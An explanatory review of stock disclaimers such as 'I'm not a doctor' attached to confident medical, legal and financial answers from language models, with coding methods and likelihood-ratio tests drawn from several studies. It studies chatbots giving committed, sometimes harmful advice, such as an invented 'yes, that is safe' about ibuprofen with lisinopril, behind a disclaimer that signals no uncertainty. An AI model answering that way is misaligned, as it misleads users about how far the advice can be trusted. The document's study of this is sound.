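# Stock disclaimers attached to confident answers from language models

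## What a stock disclaimer says about an answer

A stock disclaimer is a ready-made sentence about a speaker's status or general fallibility, such as "I'm not a doctor" or "this is not legal advice". Its wording doesn't change with the answer it accompanies. Language models sometimes put one before medical, legal or financial advice and then give the advice without expressing any doubt about it. Anyone who evaluates or designs such answers needs to know what a user can learn about the advice from the disclaimer.

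In an invented exchange, a user who takes lisinopril, a tablet for high blood pressure, has a headache and asks a chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen. The chatbot replies, "I'm not a doctor, but yes, that is safe."

### Why "yes" is wrong for some patients

Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, a drug that relaxes and widens the blood vessels. Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID). According to the US prescribing label in RemedyRepack's *Lisinopril tablets, for oral use* (2026), taking the two together may worsen kidney function, possibly as far as acute kidney failure, in patients who are elderly, are short of fluid (including anyone on a diuretic, or water pill) or already have poor kidney function. The harm is usually reversible. The label does not forbid the combination but recommends periodic checks of kidney function. It also warns that NSAIDs may weaken lisinopril's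 effect on blood pressure, and it does not limit this warning to those groups.

The NHS's page for patients, *Lisinopril*, also lists ibuprofen among the medicines that may not mix well with the drug. Healthify, a New Zealand health site for patients, specifically warns people who take lisinopril, a diuretic and an NSAID together.

A fit forty-year-old woman who takes two tablets for a headache may well come to no harm, but a woman of seventy-eight on lisinopril and a diuretic falls into two of the label's risk groups. The user in the exchange did not mention age, kidneys or other tablets, and the model did not ask, so its "safe" covers both women. The disclaimer "I'm not a doctor" doesn't help either woman tell whether she is at risk, and it would be just as true in front of a correct answer about paracetamol.

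### Five kinds of wording

Several sorts of cautious language could have gone into that reply, and people tend to lump them together.

| Term | Meaning | In the ibuprofen exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Stock disclaimer | A ready-made sentence about the speaker's status or general fallibility that does not change with the answer | "I'm not a doctor." |
| Referral | Advice to consult a professional | "Ask your pharmacist first." |
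| Hedge | Wording that weakens one particular claim | "That is probably safe." |
| Specific caveat | A statement of what in this answer may be wrong, why, and what would change it | "This is wrong if you also take a water pill, because the mix can harm your kidneys." |
| Committed answer | An answer whose main claim or recommendation carries no hedge | "Yes, that is safe." |

A stock disclaimer and a committed answer in the same response make up what the following sections call the pairing.

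Disclaimers are easy to confuse with referrals. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis and colleagues (2026) put 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025 and rated every response on a single five-step scale. "I am not a doctor" is the second step, and the three above it are referrals of increasing urgency. Each response was rated only by the highest step it reached, so a reply that contained both "I'm not a doctor" and "see your GP" was recorded only as a referral. The researchers combined the two because they regard a disclaimer as a precursor to a referral. But their own results suggest that referrals differ from a stock disclaimer, which never changes, because all four models gave more explicit referrals when the case was more urgent. A patient can therefore learn something about her situation from a referral, even if she learns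 little about whether the answer is correct.

Some of the literature also calls both hedges and specific caveats "hedging". *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* uses "lexical hedging" for softening words and "discourse-based hedging" for an acknowledged limitation, such as that a finding may be unreliable because the sample was small. Discourse-based hedging is close to a specific caveat because it gives the reader something to check, unlike a word such as "probably".

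Even "probably" is an imperfect guide to what a speaker believes. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, doctors may soften the news by calling a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and cautious wording also protects speakers from blame. A hedge can therefore mislead, as a stock disclaimer can, but it at least applies to a particular claim.

### Status, responsibility and error

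A user can take "I'm not a doctor" in three ways. It can be a remark about status, which is true and somewhat useful to anyone who had mistaken the chatbot for a clinician. It can be a remark about responsibility, roughly "don't blame me if this goes badly". Legal Choices, a public guide to legal terms, lists a notice to limit responsibility among the meanings of "disclaimer". It can also be a warning that the answer is likelier to be wrong than it sounds.

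The disclaimer gives her a reason to doubt the "yes" only if it means the answer might be wrong. Whether a company would owe her compensation doesn't affect what ibuprofen does to her kidneys.

Some stock phrases carry information about error. *Why Disclaimers Don't Belong in Patient Charts (2026)*, an article for clinicians, criticises the use of "dictated but not read" in notes. Clinicians add such phrases to protect themselves, but the article argues that they still have a duty to review and correct the note. Yet when the phrase is true, nobody has proofread the note, so a reader should expect slips. "I'm not a doctor" has no comparable link to how the model arrived at this particular "yes".

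Status can still affect belief indirectly. *We Might Be Wrong (2019)* describes formal models of testimony in which a listener holds two interacting probabilities, one that the source is reliable and one that the claim is true. As a simplified example, suppose the user starts out thinking "safe" and "unsafe" equally likely, and takes the chatbot to be right nine times in ten, whichever the truth is. After the "yes" she should be 90 per cent sure. If "I'm not a doctor" is news to her and lowers her estimate of the chatbot's accuracy to seven times in ten, she should be 70 per cent sure.

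A user who learns from a stock disclaimer that she is talking to a program may trust its answers less, but she can make that adjustment only once. A user who already knew has no reason to make it. The adjustment also applies to right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help a user tell them apart. The disclaimer could do that only if it appeared more often on wrong answers than on right ones. The likelihood ratio, a test described later, measures whether it does.

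### What the preface does in human talk

People used disclaimers long before chatbots did. The sociologists Hewitt and Stokes named the device in "Disclaimers" (1975), part of a project on how people protect their identities in conversation when they expect a remark to count against them. Weatherall's encyclopedia entry *Disclaimer* (2023) repeats two of their examples, "I'm not prejudiced but" and "I know this sounds stupid". She defines a disclaimer as a way for speakers to deflect a judgement they expect others to make about them.

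A speaker uses a disclaimer when she notices that what she is about to say invites an unwelcome conclusion about her, for instance that she is a bigot or a fool. She names that conclusion before anyone else can, distances herself from it, and then makes the remark anyway. *Multifunctional Disclaimers in Thai Communication* (Toomaneejinda and Paksasuk, 2024) describes the same two-part structure, a distancing preface followed by the critical statement.

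A disclaimer placed before a statement addresses how others will judge the speaker and leaves the statement unchanged. Weatherall reproduces a passage from an interview study of racism by Potter and Wetherell, in which a respondent denies being "anti them all" and then complains about people who come only to use the welfare system. Nobody would think the denial withdraws the complaint, and if anything it makes the complaint easier to voice.

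A speaker who says "I'm not a doctor, but yes, that is safe" concedes the objection "who are you to give medical advice?" and sets it aside. They still offer "that is safe" as true, for the listener to act on. The disclaimer doesn't weaken this claim, so the speaker can coherently say "I'm not a doctor, and I'm certain that it is safe." By contrast, "It is probably safe, and I'm certain that it is safe" sounds contradictory, because "probably" weakens the claim that the second half asserts in full.

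Stock disclaimers also appear in law. *Legal Advice (2019)*, an essay by a writer who publishes legal information, asks why information about the law offered to guide a decision would not be "advice" and "legal", and what calling it something else achieves. It concludes that the usual disclaimers are jargon, and that jargon tells people nothing.

This argument concerns what the words commit a speaker to, but listeners can infer more, sometimes with good reason. A friend who says "I'm not a doctor, but" usually doesn't say it before every opinion, so her choice to say it may show that she feels unsure. Weatherall also cites research in which "I don't know" works as a hedge when placed before a claim, and a study of Swedish doctors who use the equivalent phrase to mark limits on what they are in a position to know. A preface can therefore signal uncertainty about the claim that follows. Whether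 a model's preface does so depends on whether the model uses it selectively, which nobody can tell from a single reply.

People interpret disclaimers differently. Toomaneejinda and Paksasuk found that people may take a disclaimer as insincere, while a participant in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* liked one because "it shows that you're a real company". Experiments are needed to find out how users in general interpret them.

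### Calibration, and how models learn to sound sure

A speaker is calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a model answers a hundred questions with "I'm 80 per cent sure" and gets eighty of them right, it is calibrated at that level. Words can also express confidence, though less precisely than percentages. Answers with "probably" should be wrong more often than answers with a plain "yes".

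*Rhetorical Candour*, a piece on academic writing, sets a similar standard without numbers. A writer's commitment (how certain the claim sounds) should match its warrant (how well the evidence supports it). A firm answer is fine when it has that support. For example, the NHS's *Taking lisinopril with other medicines and herbal supplements* says that low-dose aspirin, at 75 mg a day, is safe to take with lisinopril, and it limits the claim to that dose. The chatbot's "yes" sounds equally firm, but the model lacked the facts it needed to answer. Adding "I'm not a doctor" doesn't change the answer's commitment or its warrant.

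Training shapes how firm a model sounds. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of mostly human writing. They then use preference training. In its common form, people compare answers to the same question and pick the one they like better, a second model learns to predict their picks, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Developers also write rules for how the model should behave and train it on examples or ratings that apply them.

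Preference training rewards calibrated wording only as far as raters can recognise it. A rater who does not know that ibuprofen can be risky with lisinopril may well prefer the reply that gives a clear answer.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

One explanation for attaching a stock disclaimer to a confident answer is that the combination satisfies two pressures and gives the user no information about how doubtful the answer is. This explanation contains three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

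1. The pairing meets liability pressure, the pull of the developer's legal and reputational exposure. If the woman of seventy-eight takes the tablets and ends up in hospital, the company can point to "I'm not a doctor".
2. The pairing meets approval pressure, the pull of user or rater preference. The user wanted a yes or a no, and she got one.
3. The disclaimer conveys no uncertainty. Nothing in it tells her whether this "yes" is shakier than the last one.

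A company might want the disclaimer because it hopes for protection from liability, even if a court would later refuse that protection. The reason for including a disclaimer is therefore separate from its legal effect.

Research on human speakers gives mixed evidence about whether expressing doubt lowers approval. *How authority affects social evaluations of negotiation words* reports that hedges made speakers seem less knowledgeable, whatever their level of authority. If users judge models similarly, a disclaimer that leaves the claim itself unhedged might let a model look careful without seeming less knowledgeable. But *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which college students read news articles about cancer research. When the scientist behind a study acknowledged its limitations, students rated both the scientist and the journalist as more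 trustworthy, and their ratings of expertise did not change. People therefore don't seem to penalise every admission of doubt, and a confident "yes" may not always win more approval.

A stock disclaimer can do some good even if it gives no information about whether the answer is wrong. *Intuition-Talk* defends phrases that hedge an assertion but may add nothing to its content, arguing that bald assertions leave the audience no room to disagree. For example, a user who reads "I'm not a doctor" may feel freer to ask someone else.

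Three rival explanations deserve a hearing.

- **An honest notice of scope.** The model is not a doctor and cannot examine anyone. Some users may not keep that in mind, and telling them is worthwhile whether or not it protects the company.
- **A habit copied from human text.** Reis and colleagues open their paper by calling "I'm not a doctor, but..." a typical response from considerate laypeople. A model that learned to predict what such people write could reproduce the phrase with no push from lawyers or raters.
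- **A developer's explicit rule.** Somebody may have written an instruction to add the sentence to medical answers, and the model follows it.

Models may add the disclaimer because they copied the habit or because they follow an explicit rule. These explanations compete with the claims about liability and approval, but they don't affect the claim that the disclaimer conveys no uncertainty, since a copied sentence can be as uninformative as a defensive one. Reading the disclaimer as a notice of scope challenges that claim more directly. If models used the disclaimer mainly when they lacked something they needed for a good answer, it would mark the weaker answers, and the claim would be false. The ibuprofen reply is weak evidence for this reading, because a useful notice of scope would have mentioned the missing facts about age, kidneys and other tablets.

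These explanations can also overlap. If a developer wrote a rule because its lawyers asked for one, finding the rule would not be evidence against liability pressure as an explanation.

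## Counting how often a disclaimer accompanies a committed answer

Measuring how often a stock disclaimer accompanies a committed answer, as in the ibuprofen exchange, requires a count over many answers. Researchers have to choose the prompts, then mark each answer separately for a stock disclaimer, the commitment of its main claim, and any referral. They then check that different coders give the same marks and cross-tabulate disclaimers against commitment. Researchers have done much of this on a large scale for mental health questions, but without the cross-tabulation.

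### Choosing the prompts

The wording of a prompt can change both what a model claims and how firmly it claims it. Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* (2023), using a dataset called UPHILL. They took health claims that fact-checkers had already rated, such as the false claim that vegetarians are unaffected by COVID, and presented each to chatbots in five ways, ranging from a neutral question to an instruction to write an article citing evidence for the claim. ChatGPT's answers supported 26% of the false claims when the prompt was a neutral question and 62% when it asked for an article. Prompts that presuppose a claim is true will therefore produce more endorsements than neutral questions.

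Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, assembled 500 medical questions based on what people type into search engines, with 100 in each of five areas, including emergencies and drug interactions. They asked every model each question three times because a model's answer to the same question can vary.

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) controlled the wording more tightly. They wrote 19 short case descriptions, most about psychiatric conditions, in three voices each: a clinician's chart shorthand, a relative's plain English and a patient's hurried typing. They paired each version with each of five questions, for a total of 285 prompts. One question was open ("What would you recommend for me?"), and the others asked about medication, therapy, procedures and apps.

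Two of their choices are worth copying. They phrased the four specific questions so that "no" was a possible reply ("Are there any medications you would recommend...?"), since "What medications would you recommend?" presupposes that the patient needs some. They also included two cases in which treatment was probably unnecessary, a recent bereavement and a spell of ordinary stress. When asked the open question, models recommended an average of 1.6 interventions for the stress case, compared with 11.8 across all the cases, so how much treatment they recommended depended on the description.

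How people access the model also matters. Flathers and colleagues sent each prompt as a single message through the developers' programming interfaces, with no system prompt (the standing instructions a product's operator places before a conversation). Consumer apps add such instructions, and often memory and web search, so their users may see more or fewer disclaimers. Some products also remind users outside the conversation not to rely on the model for medical decisions, and counting disclaimers only in the answer text misses those reminders.

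### Three marks for every answer

A coder needs to record disclaimers and referrals as separate items. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well models help people find information, combines them in one scoring item, under which an answer fails if it gives personal high-stakes guidance with "no disclaimer or professional referral". Either "I'm not a doctor" or "ask your pharmacist" can therefore keep an answer from failing.

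Sharma and colleagues counted statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" and excluded suggestions to consult a physician. Flathers and colleagues gave their coders two checkboxes, one for a statement that the model is not a doctor or not qualified, and one for advice to consult a professional.

Commitment is harder to code, because the coder must first find the main claim and then decide whether anything weakens it. An answer such as "yes, that is safe if your kidneys are healthy" is firm but applies to fewer people than a plain "yes" would. A sensible approach is to put conditional answers in their own category and report the results with and without them.

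Kaur and colleagues did something close to this when they read answers that supported false claims and separated unconditional agreement from qualified agreement. Flathers and colleagues instead wanted to find out what models recommend, so they counted conditional recommendations, such as a drug suggested "if the first one fails", the same as outright ones.

That choice makes a large difference for some drugs. Benzodiazepines, for example, are sedatives that carry a risk of dependence. Of 541 answers that mentioned one for generalised anxiety, 539 included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that it isn't the first choice. An answer with one of these qualifications can still count as recommending the drug, but few readers would call it unhedged.

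A similar gap appears in finance. *Between the Lines* (2026), on detecting investment advice in chatbot conversations, uses a five-point scale from declining the request to fully satisfying it. The scale records whether the model gave the advice but not how firmly the model worded it.

### Phrase matching, human coders and model judges

Phrase matching takes the least work of any coding method. A program searches every answer for set patterns, and anyone who runs the same patterns gets the same count. Sharma and colleagues searched for variations on "I am an AI" and "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and added a manual review. The method suits stock disclaimers unusually well because their wording varies little. But it misses paraphrases such as "I have no medical training", and it can pick up "I am an AI" in a sentence that has nothing to do with qualifications.

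A keyword search is much worse at identifying committed answers than at finding disclaimers, because it can't distinguish a "probably" that weakens the main claim from one that weakens only a side remark.

People can tell whether a disclaimer accompanies a committed answer, but they are slow and they disagree. Flathers and colleagues had eight coders from their own team read 300 answers, with two coders reading each one. They used the first 100 answers to find faults in the coding guide and kept the other 200 for a final test. One fault was in the rule for referrals, which they revised to also count advice to talk to a clinician already treating the patient, such as "discuss this with his psychiatrist".

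The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, with a fixed prompt, to code all 35,055 answers. They then compared its marks on the 200 test answers with the human coders' marks.

| Item coded | Agreement between two people | Alpha | Agreement between judge and people | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is not a doctor or not qualified | 93% | .79 | 92% | .70 |
| Advises consulting a professional | 77% | .39 | 82% | .44 |
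| Advises against an intervention, or does not | – | .84 | – | .83 |
| Stance on an intervention, in four categories | – | .61 | – | .67 |

Alpha is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that coders would reach by chance. It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. The referral row shows why the correction is necessary. The coders ticked the referral box on 74% of answers. Two people who ticked it that often at random would agree on about 62% of answers, so agreement could exceed chance by at most 38 percentage points. The coders exceeded it by about 15 points, and 15 out of 38 is roughly the .39 in the table.

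Coders recognised stock disclaimers more reliably than referrals. This isn't surprising, since "I'm not a doctor" is a fixed formula, while a referral can be a passing remark about what "your prescriber" will monitor. The judge found referrals in 85% of the test answers and the human coders found them in 74%, so the judge's referral rate for the full set is probably somewhat higher than human coders would report. The gap can't be used to correct that rate precisely, because the test sample deliberately included a higher proportion of unusual answers than the full set.

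The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, also warrants care because it was one of the 41 models audited. The comparison with human coders gives some protection, but a judge from outside the list would have been better.

In both studies, coders disagreed mostly about whether an answer was committed. In the first round of coding for *Curbside Chatbots*, nearly all the disagreement was over whether an answer recommended an intervention or merely mentioned it. Kaur and two colleagues coded 134 answers by hand and agreed 82% of the time. They mostly disagreed over whether an answer supported the claim or stayed neutral, and these answers often argued both ways.

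Kaur and colleagues then used GPT-3.5 to judge automatically whether an answer agreed with a claim. It scored 0.90 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and reaches 1 for a perfect coder. But they calculated this score on 463 answers on which all the human coders agreed, so it is weak evidence of how well the judge handles difficult answers. They also noticed that the judge undercounted neutral answers.

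Judges are weakest on hedged answers, which can distort a count of how often disclaimers accompany committed answers. A judge that treats half-hearted support as support will find too many committed answers. A good validation sample would include plenty of hedged answers, and the researcher would report agreement on commitment separately, because high agreement on the disclaimer doesn't show that the commitment labels are reliable.

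### Cross-tabulating 200 answers

Suppose that someone codes 200 answers from one model to a set of medical questions and gets the following invented table.

| | Committed | Hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a stock disclaimer | 102 | 18 | 120 |
| Without one | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

Of the 200 answers, 102 (51%) are committed and carry a disclaimer. The model commits equally often with and without one, in 85% of the answers that have a disclaimer (102 of 120) and 85% of those that don't (68 of 80). The 51% figure therefore does not show that the model has learned to cover bold advice with a disclaimer.

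Of the model's answers, 60% carry a disclaimer and 85% are committed. The two are independent, so the pairing rate, the share of answers that are committed and carry a disclaimer, is 0.60 × 0.85 = 51%. A model that often adds disclaimers and seldom hedges will have a high pairing rate even if it adds the disclaimers at random.

The same 51% is also compatible with quite different behaviour. If the top row stayed the same and all 80 answers without a disclaimer were committed, commitment would be 85% with a disclaimer and 100% without, so a disclaimer would be a mild sign of a hedged answer. If only 40 of those 80 were committed, the rate without a disclaimer would fall to 50%, as one would expect if the model used disclaimers in place of hedges. The pairing rate is identical in all these cases, so telling them apart requires comparing the rows.

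With 120 answers in one row and 80 in the other, the margin of error on the difference is about ten percentage points in either direction, so a table of this size could fail to show a modest link. The table also doesn't record whether the answers were right, and a model could be equally firm in both rows but make more mistakes in one of them.

Each model also needs its own table, because pooling models can produce a link between disclaimers and committed answers that no single model shows. Suppose model A adds a disclaimer to 90 of its 100 answers, and half of its answers are committed, whether or not they have a disclaimer. Model B adds one to 10 of its 100, and 90% of its answers are committed, again with or without a disclaimer. In the combined table, 54% of answers with a disclaimer are committed, against 86% of those without, because most of the disclaimers come from model A, which gives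 fewer committed answers.

### The counts for 41 models

Pooling results across models can mislead, because models differ widely in how often they use the disclaimer. Flathers and colleagues put their 285 prompts to 41 models from eight developers, three times each, and collected 35,055 answers. The judge found a referral in 85% of them and a not-a-doctor disclaimer in 11%.

Hardly any model's rate is near that 11%. Twenty-one of the 41 models used the disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, and the median rate was 1.9%, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus used it in 91%. Every model gave the same number of answers, so each model's share of the disclaimers is proportional to its rate. About a fifth of the disclaimers came from Qwen 3.5 Plus alone, and nearly three-fifths came from five models (Qwen 3.5 Plus, Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Grok 4.5).

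The subject of the question mattered less. Across the 19 cases, the rate ranged from 7% for bereavement to 14% for depression. The type of help requested had a clearer effect, with disclaimers in 21% of answers about medication and 5% of answers about apps. Appendix H of the paper describes disclosure as "a house style rather than a property of the question". That is mostly fair, though the fourfold difference between medication and apps suggests that the question also has some effect.

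Disclaimers and referrals also varied with who seemed to be asking. The disclaimer appeared in 14% of answers to relatives and patients and 6% of answers to clinicians, and referrals fell from 95% to 66%. Some models changed much more. Claude Opus 4.5 referred patients to a professional in 86% of answers and clinicians in 18%. Qwen 3.5 Plus barely adjusted its disclaimer, and 87% of its answers to clinicians included a statement that it wasn't a doctor.

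Models may have dropped the disclaimer in response to the professional voice, the diagnosis supplied in the prompt, or both. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that had one, while the relative's version named it in six and the patient's in seven. The prompts therefore don't quite let us conclude that models drop the disclaimer for readers who don't need it.

Nobody coded how often a disclaimer accompanied a committed answer, but these figures set an upper limit, since every answer with that pairing contains a disclaimer. Allowing for the judge's mistakes, the pairing occurred in at most about 11% of answers overall, and in fewer than 2% for each of the 21 models with the lowest disclaimer rates. In its strict form, the pairing is uncommon when typical current models answer mental health questions through a programming interface, though it could be the normal way to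 answer for a handful of models.

We don't know how close the real figure comes to the ceiling. The judge extracted 494,328 mentions of interventions and classed 91.2% of them as recommended, but this doesn't show that almost every disclaimer accompanied a firm recommendation. The 91.2% covers everything the answers did not advise against, including 4.3% that they mentioned without taking a position, 1.6% that they recommended for one use and discouraged for another, and every conditional recommendation. It is also a share of interventions, and an average answer named 14 of them, so it can't be used to work out what share of answers made a firm main claim.

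Appendix H comes closest to comparing disclaimers and referrals with what the answers recommended, but its tables only break them down by voice, question, case and model. So there is no evidence here that answers with a disclaimer were firmer or softer than the rest.

The team plans to release every answer and every code when the paper is published, and anyone who then adds a code for commitment could build the table. The best models to start with would be those in the middle of the range, such as Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus. Each used the disclaimer in nearly half its answers, so each has several hundred answers with it and several hundred without. Qwen 3.5 Plus left only about 77 of its 855 answers without a disclaimer, and a model with a rate under 2% has at most 17 answers with one.

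### What chatbots did in 2023

Kaur and colleagues counted disclaimers in incorrect answers from older chatbots, which they queried in October 2023. For each of four models, they read 100 answers that had supported a false claim after a neutral question. A generic line advising the user to consult medical professionals appeared in 25 of ChatGPT's answers, 28 of GPT-4's and 32 of Bing Copilot's. InstructGPT, an earlier model with less safety training, rarely added one.

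Kaur and colleagues call these lines disclaimers, but they are referrals under the definitions used here. In one of their examples, ChatGPT was asked whether bran and soy help to cut cholesterol, a claim that their dataset labels false. It gave a committed answer, opening with "Yes, it is true" and explaining the supposed mechanism, then ended with a referral to a healthcare professional.

Such replies weren't necessarily typical. Only 11 of ChatGPT's 100 answers agreed with the false claim unconditionally, compared with 24 for Bing Copilot, 36 for GPT-4 and 78 for InstructGPT. Since 25 of the ChatGPT answers had the generic line, at least 14 of those 25 must have endorsed the claim with some other qualification. GPT-4's totals are consistent with any overlap between the generic line and unconditional agreement, from none to complete.

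The sample also can't show whether the disclaimer was more common on wrong answers than on right ones, because every answer in it supported a false claim.

In the same study, across 8,895 queries, 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 4% of GPT-4's and 2% of Bing Copilot's opened with an apparent refusal like "As an AI language model, I cannot provide [this information]". Information about the claim followed anyway in 84% of such answers from ChatGPT, 50% from GPT-4 and 92% from Bing Copilot.

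This resembles the pairing, since the answers open with a stock phrase that the rest of the text does not follow. But the information after that phrase was not always a committed answer. Bing Copilot, for instance, either debunked the claim or described related topics neutrally. Coders need to read past the opening, because anyone who had marked these answers as refusals based on their first sentence would have been wrong about most of them.

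### The referral has outlasted the stock sentence

The stock disclaimer has become rare in many models, but referrals remain common. Among the models Flathers and colleagues tested, the old GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the disclaimer in 13% of its answers and a referral in 93%. The much newer GPT-5.6 Sol never gave the disclaimer but still gave a referral in 91%. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 gave the disclaimer in 23% of its answers and a referral in 90%, while its successor, Kimi K3, gave the disclaimer in 1% and a referral in 80%.

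The older models already referred people to professionals about as often as the newer ones, so it would be misleading to say that the referral replaced the disclaimer. Many newer models still refer people but no longer add the disclaimer. This change has not reached every developer. Grok 4.6 still used the disclaimer in 28% of answers, down from 47% for Grok 4.3, and the two DeepSeek models used it in 14% and 16%. Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern across families or generations, and some of the possible comparisons in their data are between a large model and a small one.

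Other medical counts also show a decline in disclaimers, but at different levels. Sharma and colleagues, who did not count referrals as disclaimers, found that disclaimers fell from 26.3% of answers to medical questions in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. Reis and colleagues used a combined scale that does not give a full count of disclaimers.

For law, the nearest equivalent is *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, a study of whether chatbots do work that American courts reserve for lawyers. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) built their prompts from 65 court cases in which someone without a licence had given legal help, in areas such as immigration and foreclosure. They ran the prompts on 23 models released between 2023 and 2026 and classified 26,910 answers by whether each gave legal advice and whether it referred the user to a lawyer or another legal resource.

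The study found legal advice, meaning law applied to the user's own situation, in 58.4% of the answers. Newer models gave more of it and recommended lawyers less often. The study doesn't show how often a disclaimer accompanies a committed answer, because neither of its two codes covers the stock disclaimer and advice about a person's situation can be hedged. Coding the same answers for "I am not a lawyer" and for commitment would produce a close legal counterpart of the 200-answer table.

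Escher and colleagues give one suggestive comparison of replies to a user who had shouted "I resign, effective immediately" at a manager and asked whether it counted. GPT-3.5 Turbo began its reply with "I am not a lawyer, but I can offer some general information". GPT-5.5 began by assuming that the user was in California and said that the employer "may very likely" treat the outburst as a resignation. Instead of the stock disclaimer, the newer reply has a hedge and a stated assumption, which a user in Texas could notice and correct. This is a single example, and the researchers took the older reply from a public collection of chats but generated the newer one themselves.

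In finance, the counts cover the content of the advice more than the disclaimers attached to it. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) compared people's prompts with a model's answers and found that high-yield savings accounts came up in 59% of the answers but only 3.5% of the prompts. Vanguard investment products were named in 7% of the answers, although fewer than 3% of the people had mentioned any particular fund or share by its ticker symbol. Models evidently give specific financial suggestions without being asked for them. But an answer can name a fund and still hedge on whether to buy it, so these figures don't measure how often the model committed to a recommendation or how often "this is not financial advice" came with it.

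## Testing whether the disclaimer tracks the chance of error

Testing whether a disclaimer tracks the chance of error requires marking every answer right or wrong, as well as recording which answers carry the disclaimer. The tester then calculates the likelihood ratio by dividing the share of wrong answers that carry the disclaimer by the share of right answers that do. If the ratio is 1, answers with the disclaimer are just as likely to be wrong as answers without it. If it is above 1, they are more likely to be wrong. If it is below 1, they are less likely to be wrong, which is the opposite of what a disclaimer implies.

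### The same mistakes with two different caveats

Suppose a model answers 1,000 medical questions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reader who knows only this should give any one answer a 10% chance of being wrong.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and attaches "I'm not a doctor" to 95% of the wrong answers and 95% of the right ones. The disclaimer then appears on 95 wrong answers and 855 right ones. An answer with the disclaimer has a 10% chance of being wrong (95 out of 950), the same as the overall error rate, so seeing it gives a reader who knows that rate no reason to change her estimate.

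Suppose instead that the model adds a caveat to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The caveat then appears on 60 wrong answers and 90 right ones, so 40% of the answers with it are wrong. Of the 850 answers without it, 40 are wrong, or just under 5%.

| Share of answers with the caveat | Wrong answers with it | Right answers with it | Chance of error with it | Chance of error without it |
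|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of wrong, 95% of right | 95 | 855 | 10% | 10% |
| 60% of wrong, 10% of right | 60 | 90 | 40% | 4.7% |

The second caveat has a likelihood ratio of 6, which readers can use to recalculate the chance of error for a different error rate. A 10% chance of error means odds of 1 wrong answer to 9 right ones. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 6 to 9, or a 40% chance of error. For a model that is wrong half the time, the odds start at 1 to 1 and become 6 to 1, or an 86% chance of error.

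A sentence that appears on nearly every answer can't have a high ratio. If 95% of right answers carry it, the ratio is only 1.05 even if every wrong answer carries it too. According to *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its responses about hip X-rays. At that rate, seeing the disclaimer could raise a reader's estimate of the chance of error from 10% to 10.3% at most. A reader could in principle learn more from its absence, if the few answers without it were all correct, but few people would notice a missing sentence.

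### Deciding which answers are wrong

Open-ended advice is harder to grade than exam questions, which come with an answer key. For example, telling a patient that she can take ibuprofen may be fine if she is 40 and wrong if she is 78. The tester has to specify the patient's age and other relevant details before grading, and should hide the disclaimer from the graders so that it can't sway them.

Graders can agree and still make the same mistake. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) had two people mark models' answers to factual questions. The two agreed on correctness for 92.5% of the answers they both marked. But both had been marking requests for clarification as wrong answers, and a later audit moved 247 clarification requests and refusals into a separate category. Many of these replies open with something like "I'm not sure which team you mean", so counting them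 as errors would probably have made hedging look more informative than it was.

The test also needs a lot of answers. A model that is wrong 10% of the time produces only 20 wrong answers in 200. If 12 of those 20 carry a disclaimer, the true disclaimer rate on wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

### A direct test on eye complaints

The ophthalmologists Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm came close to running this test on stock disclaimers in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025). They wrote ten short descriptions of eye complaints as a patient might word them, and entered each one five times into each chatbot. They noted whether the chatbot said that it wasn't a physician or couldn't give a diagnosis, and whether anything in its answers could harm the patient. They judged half of ChatGPT-4o's answers and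 38% of DeepSeek R1's potentially harmful.

They then checked whether the complaints that drew the most disclaimers also drew the most harmful answers. They found almost no relationship for DeepSeek R1 and a weak inverse one for ChatGPT-4o, whose harmful answers were somewhat more common where disclaimers were rarer.

The published counts for DeepSeek R1 allow a closer estimate of the likelihood ratio because, with one exception, the model put the disclaimer in either all five answers to a complaint or none of them. Of its 19 potentially harmful answers, 10 or 11 must have carried the disclaimer, and of the other 31, 19 or 18 did. The likelihood ratio is therefore between 0.86 and 1. All five answers about a corneal erosion (a scraped eye surface) and all five about sudden double vision were potentially harmful, but only those about the corneal erosion had the disclaimer. ChatGPT-4o used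 the disclaimer less uniformly, so its counts only narrow the ratio to between 0.24 and 1.17.

This evidence is thin. Five answers to the same complaint tend to resemble each other, so the study has closer to ten independent observations per chatbot than fifty. The researchers also judged harm themselves, and a harmful answer isn't quite the same as a wrong one. But the study does measure the stock disclaimer itself, and nothing in its results suggests that the disclaimer warned anyone.

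### What a correlation across models can show

A much larger study seems at first to show the opposite. Besides the 500 text questions described earlier, Sharma and colleagues gave models 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 images of skin conditions, each with a patient's question such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They ran the tests in early 2025 and used the same narrow definition of a disclaimer, which excluded advice to see a doctor.

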